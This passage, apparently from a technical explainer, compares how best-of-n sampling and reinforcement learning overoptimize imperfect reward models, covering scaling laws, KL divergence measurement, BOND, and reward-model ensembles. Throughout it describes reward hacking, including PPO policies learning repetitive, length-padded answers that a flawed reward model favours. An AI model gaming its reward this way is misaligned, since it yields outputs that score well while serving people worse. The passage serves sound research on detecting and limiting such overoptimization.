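The next table uses made-up constants that give both curves the same maximum. Best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.2, as in the earlier example, while reinforcement learning has α = 0.652 and β = 0.25.

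| KL divergence (nats) | Gain with best-of-n | Gain with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.06 |
| 12.5 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 1.25 (peak) |

Gao and colleagues found in their data that reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n both to improve gold reward and to overoptimize. Reinforcement learning looks more robust at 12.5 nats in the table only because it is at an earlier point on its own curve. In this example, its gain doesn't return to zero until 185 nats.

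The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to β. Reducing β by a fifth moves it from 25 nats to 92, but moves the best-of-n peak only from 6.25 to 9.8. A small error in estimating β could therefore put the predicted reinforcement learning peak far from the real one. In the experiments, α for reinforcement learning was nearly the same for proxy reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew.

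The logarithmic law for reinforcement learning can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite but made predictions substantially less accurate at larger divergences. They also tried d(α − βd^γ), which has a finite slope but needs a third constant. With γ = 1, this is the best-of-n law. The best fits for reinforcement learning had small values of γ, for which d^γ is approximately 1 + γ log d, so the expression is close to the logarithmic law.

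The logarithm may not be specific to reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, which train a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold reward. Quality again rose and then fell as divergence increased. The reinforcement learning law fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, had about the same error. The different scales of the two curves in the 2022 experiments are therefore better evidence than their different formulas that best-of-n and reinforcement learning differ.

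Gao and colleagues also used the law to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during reinforcement learning. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, its gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

In the table's example, four rounds would raise the gain at 25 nats from 1.25 to 2.98. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must also fail for very short rounds, because the law doesn't hold near zero.

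### Comparing the methods at equal proxy reward

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. This agrees with the 2020 finding on summaries. However, reinforcement learning initially needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

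Best-of-n was therefore more efficient per nat, but reinforcement learning produced the better policy if stopped at the right time. WebGPT reported the opposite ranking, so neither result establishes which method is better in general. Gao and colleagues also used mostly default PPO settings, and they warn that other settings might produce different trends.

They then added KL penalties of various sizes. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but made no measurable difference to the gold reward, so it widened the gap between the two. A run with a larger penalty followed the same gold curve but settled at an earlier point on it, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

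### Why training uses more divergence

The tilted policy, which is the ideal solution to the KL-penalized reinforcement learning objective, gets at least as much proxy reward as best-of-n at any given divergence, so that objective can't explain the extra divergence seen in reinforcement learning. The extra divergence must come from how training searches for a solution or from training without a KL penalty.

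Gao and colleagues point to how each method moves away from the reference policy. Best-of-n always draws from the reference policy, and doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats to the KL divergence. PPO applies each update to the policy produced by the previous update. If the updates keep pushing in a similar direction, the distance from the reference policy grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the KL divergence grows with the square of that distance. A run with a divergence of 5 nats after 500 steps would reach 20 nats after 1,000. In the 2022 experiments without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the step count.

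This explains how quickly reinforcement learning moves away from the reference policy, but not why it gains less reward per nat. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and we steadily increase the strength λ of the tilted policy. Its divergence, λ²σ²/2, also grows quadratically, but at every λ the policy still gets the most reward possible for that divergence.

The waste comes from changes that have nothing to do with reward. To separate them, we can sort the responses to a prompt into narrow bands of proxy reward. If s is the band that a response falls in, the KL divergence splits exactly into two parts:

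$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The first part measures how far the policy has shifted toward higher bands. The second measures how much the mix of responses within each band has changed, which has almost no effect on proxy reward. For best-of-n, the second part is close to zero, because responses with nearly equal scores become more likely by nearly the same factor (if exact ties are broken at random). A trained policy, however, can strongly favor some responses over others with nearly the same score. If a band contains 1,000 equally likely responses and training leaves only one of them, the divergence within that band is 6.9 nats, with almost no gain in proxy reward.

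Reinforcement learning is likely to cause many changes unrelated to reward. Each update uses a limited batch of samples, so it reinforces whatever wording the high-scoring ones happen to contain. The model also uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update for one prompt changes the responses to others. The WebGPT researchers noted that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of their model's output. Gao and colleagues point out that changes unrelated to reward can increase the divergence without increasing either the proxy or the gold reward, but they don't estimate how much of PPO's divergence comes from these changes.

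Their results with KL penalties only partly fit this explanation. A penalty discourages useless changes, and it did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence. But it did not improve the gold reward, which it should have done if useless changes were the whole problem.

### How each method's divergence is measured

The divergences on the two horizontal axes are also calculated differently. The best-of-n formula gives an upper bound, so using the true divergence instead could only widen the gap, and probably not by much when answers are long and scores are finely graded.

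Errors in the estimate for reinforcement learning can be much larger. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, note that the average of sampled log-ratios is noisy and can come out negative, which a true KL divergence never does. For PPO, they instead averaged half the square of the log-ratio. This is accurate for small changes but not for large ones. For a normal distribution whose mean has shifted, a true divergence of K nats gives an average of

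$$K + \tfrac{1}{2}K^2.$$

A true divergence of 10 nats would then appear as 60, and a reading of 150 would correspond to only 16. These figures assume that the calculation squares the log-ratio of a whole response. The distortion would be much smaller if the researchers squared each token's log-ratio and added up the results, because a single token's ratio usually changes less. It's unclear from the printed formula which version the researchers used. Coste and colleagues do warn that their KL scales for PPO and best-of-n differ, so their plots can't show how many more nats PPO needed.

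### Policies trained to imitate best-of-n

Training a policy to imitate best-of-n partly tests this explanation. Like PPO, it changes the model's weights, but its target distribution gets nearly the most reward possible for its divergence. If the trained policy is also efficient, changing weights can't be the only cause of PPO's inefficiency.

The clearest evidence comes from BOND, the method that Sessa and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. Its practical version, J-BOND, trains the model to match the best of two samples from an *anchor*, a slowly moving average of the model's own weights. Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of PPO, on Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. They ran REINFORCE with four KL penalties from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND reached a higher reward for its divergence than any of these runs.

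J-BOND's divergence also grew linearly with the number of training steps. Repeated rounds of best-of-2 should produce linear growth, since k exact rounds are equivalent to best-of-2ᵏ, whose divergence is about 0.69k − 1 nats. J-BOND doesn't carry out exact rounds, but its anchor follows the model at a steady rate.

The amount of wasted divergence can also depend on how often the anchor is updated. In another experiment, they ran J-BOND once with a continuously moving anchor and once with an anchor updated every 50 steps. Reward rose at the same rate in both runs, but divergence was significantly lower with the continuously moving anchor. An additional penalty for moving away from the anchor also improved the trade-off between reward and divergence.

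These results are good evidence that a trained policy can use less divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning does. They don't show that imitation is the reason, because part of BOND's training signal is a policy gradient. That part rewards the logarithm of a response's quantile instead of its raw score, with a KL penalty of weight 1/(n−1). J-BOND approximates this reward by penalizing only bad responses. A response that scores below both anchor samples loses log 16 points, and any other response loses nothing. A response of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so it loses log 2 on average, which is exactly what the log-quantile reward would subtract.

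The comparison also measures success by the reward used in training, not by a separate gold reward. This matters because the KL penalty in the 2022 experiments improved proxy reward per nat without improving gold reward. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the log-quantile reward is harder to exploit than a raw score, but the comparison with REINFORCE doesn't test this. The comparison also omits PPO, although they cite work in which REINFORCE-style methods outperformed PPO.

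Two other methods have the same aim. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) minimizes the KL divergence from the trained policy to the best-of-n distribution. In tests of controlled text generation, this method was on the frontier of reward and KL divergence more often than other alignment methods. A policy is on this frontier if no other policy tested has both a higher reward and a lower divergence. The method therefore had a better overall record, which doesn't necessarily mean it won every comparison.

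BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, fine-tunes a model on the best response in each batch and trains it to favor the best response over the worst. They prove that best-of-n has nearly the highest possible win rate for its divergence, but the proof applies to the exact best-of-n distribution, so a model that imitates that distribution imperfectly may do worse.

### Whether KL divergence can compare methods

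Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of one method but shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. They found smooth trends within each method, but at the same divergence, one method's policy could be near its peak while another's still had most of its improvement to come. The anchor experiment suggests that even a single method has to be defined narrowly, because two versions of J-BOND reached the same reward at different divergences.

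Divergence is still useful for some comparisons between methods because it includes unwanted changes. Those changes matter when the concern is that a model will lose existing abilities, but they matter less when measuring how strongly a policy has been optimized against the reward model.

The two methods could instead be compared at equal proxy reward, which both try to increase and which made the 2022 curves look most alike. But reward models may use different scales, so the same gain can mean different things. Average reward also doesn't show how a policy's scores are distributed. A policy that always scores 1 has the same average as one that scores 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, but the second may depend on a rare flaw in the reward model. Even two PPO runs with equal proxy reward can differ in quality, because a KL penalty increased the gap between proxy and gold reward.

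The win rate under the proxy reward avoids the problem of scale. Without ties or repeated responses, best-of-n reaches the upper limit of n/(n+1) proved by Beirami and colleagues, so a trained policy with win rate W can be matched to best-of-n with n = W/(1−W). A policy that wins 99% of the time matches best-of-99. The match becomes hard to measure for strongly optimized policies, because telling a win rate of 99.9% (about 1,000 draws) from one of 99.99% (about 10,000 draws) takes thousands of comparisons. Once a policy outscores every response from the reference policy, its win rate can't rise further.

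Coverage, the average likelihood ratio over a policy's own responses, is more useful for limiting the damage that a reward model's errors can do. Policies with the same KL divergence can have very different coverage. At 10 nats, best-of-60,000 has a coverage of about 30,000, while a normal distribution whose mean has shifted enough to produce the same divergence has a coverage of e²⁰, or about 485 million. A few very large ratios dominate the average, which makes it hard to estimate from samples. Sriraman and Block use a related measure that counts only the probability a policy gives to responses it has made more than M times as likely. For best-of-n, this measure is zero whenever M is at least n. Like KL divergence, coverage has the weakness that changes unrelated to reward also increase it.

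In principle, an experimenter could compare methods using only the first part of the split divergence, the shift between bands of proxy reward. This would ignore changes within a band and require only scores from the two policies. It would fail when the trained policy's scores lie beyond any that the reference policy produces in a feasible number of samples. No single measure replaces the others, so it is safer to plot gold reward against both divergence and proxy reward, as Gao and colleagues did.

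### Whether best-of-n predicts failures under reinforcement learning

A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning may want to test the reward model with best-of-n first. The 2022 experiments partly support this. Larger proxy reward models had lower values of β under both methods, so a test with either method would have shown that they were more robust. But gold reward peaked at a different divergence under each method.

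In 2023, Coste and colleagues ran a direct test of a remedy under both methods. They trained five copies of each reward model with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

- the average of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the five

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. Most experiments used training data with a quarter of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement among people.

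Best-of-n showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, when the reward was the ensemble's lowest score or included a penalty for disagreement among its reward models. Averaging the scores did not prevent overoptimization when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the same two conservative scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed the rest, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which made the final policy significantly worse.

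Someone who had tested these ensembles only with best-of-n would have concluded that the ensembles solved overoptimization, probably because best-of-n covered too small a range of divergence. Even with single reward models, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe under best-of-n unless they added label noise, while most of their PPO runs continued to measured divergences of up to 150 nats.

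The answers also failed in different ways. When the prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle, best-of-n with a single reward model returned a short answer that added an irrelevant flight from San Francisco. PPO returned a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport "a major hub". The paper attributes such answers to a reward model that had learned to favor length regardless of content. The original model would rarely write such a repetitive paragraph, so best-of-n would seldom have one to choose, but PPO could gradually make it more likely.

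The more recent evidence is mixed. In the 2025 benchmark experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Malik and colleagues, best-of-n identified very poor reward models but gave little indication of which good ones would work best with PPO. Recent tests also tend to stop at low divergence. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling (2026)* compares three reward models up to n = 405, or 5 nats. The responses selected by the conventional model had the highest proxy scores but the lowest scores from a separate gold reward model. A test up to 5 nats can therefore reveal a difference between reward models, but it covers only half of the 10 nats that OpenAI typically reached with reinforcement learning before true reward began to fall.

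The September 2026 scaling study by Aouad and colleagues doesn't close this gap, and the researchers leave tests with trained policies to future work. They test best-of-n and the tilted policy, which they approximate by reweighting a fixed pool of 8,192 responses to each prompt. Reweighting can't produce a response outside the pool, and the measured divergence can't exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats. The similar results for best-of-n and tilting therefore support the law for selection among ordinary responses, but don't show whether it holds when training makes new kinds of response common.

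The computation required keeps best-of-n from going much further. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 42 minutes of GPU time per prompt. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, but the trained model then needs only one generation per answer. According to OpenAI's summary, best-of-n gains more per nat when the divergence is small, while reinforcement learning uses less computation when it is large.

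Best-of-n cannot reach the largest divergences with any feasible amount of computation. Stiennon and colleagues trained one policy with PPO to a divergence of 250 nats, the largest in an experiment in which the reward model's predictions eventually became anti-correlated with human preferences. Best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ draws to reach that divergence. For a summary of 48 tokens, it averages 5.2 nats per token, so each token was typically about 180 times as likely under the trained policy as under the original model.
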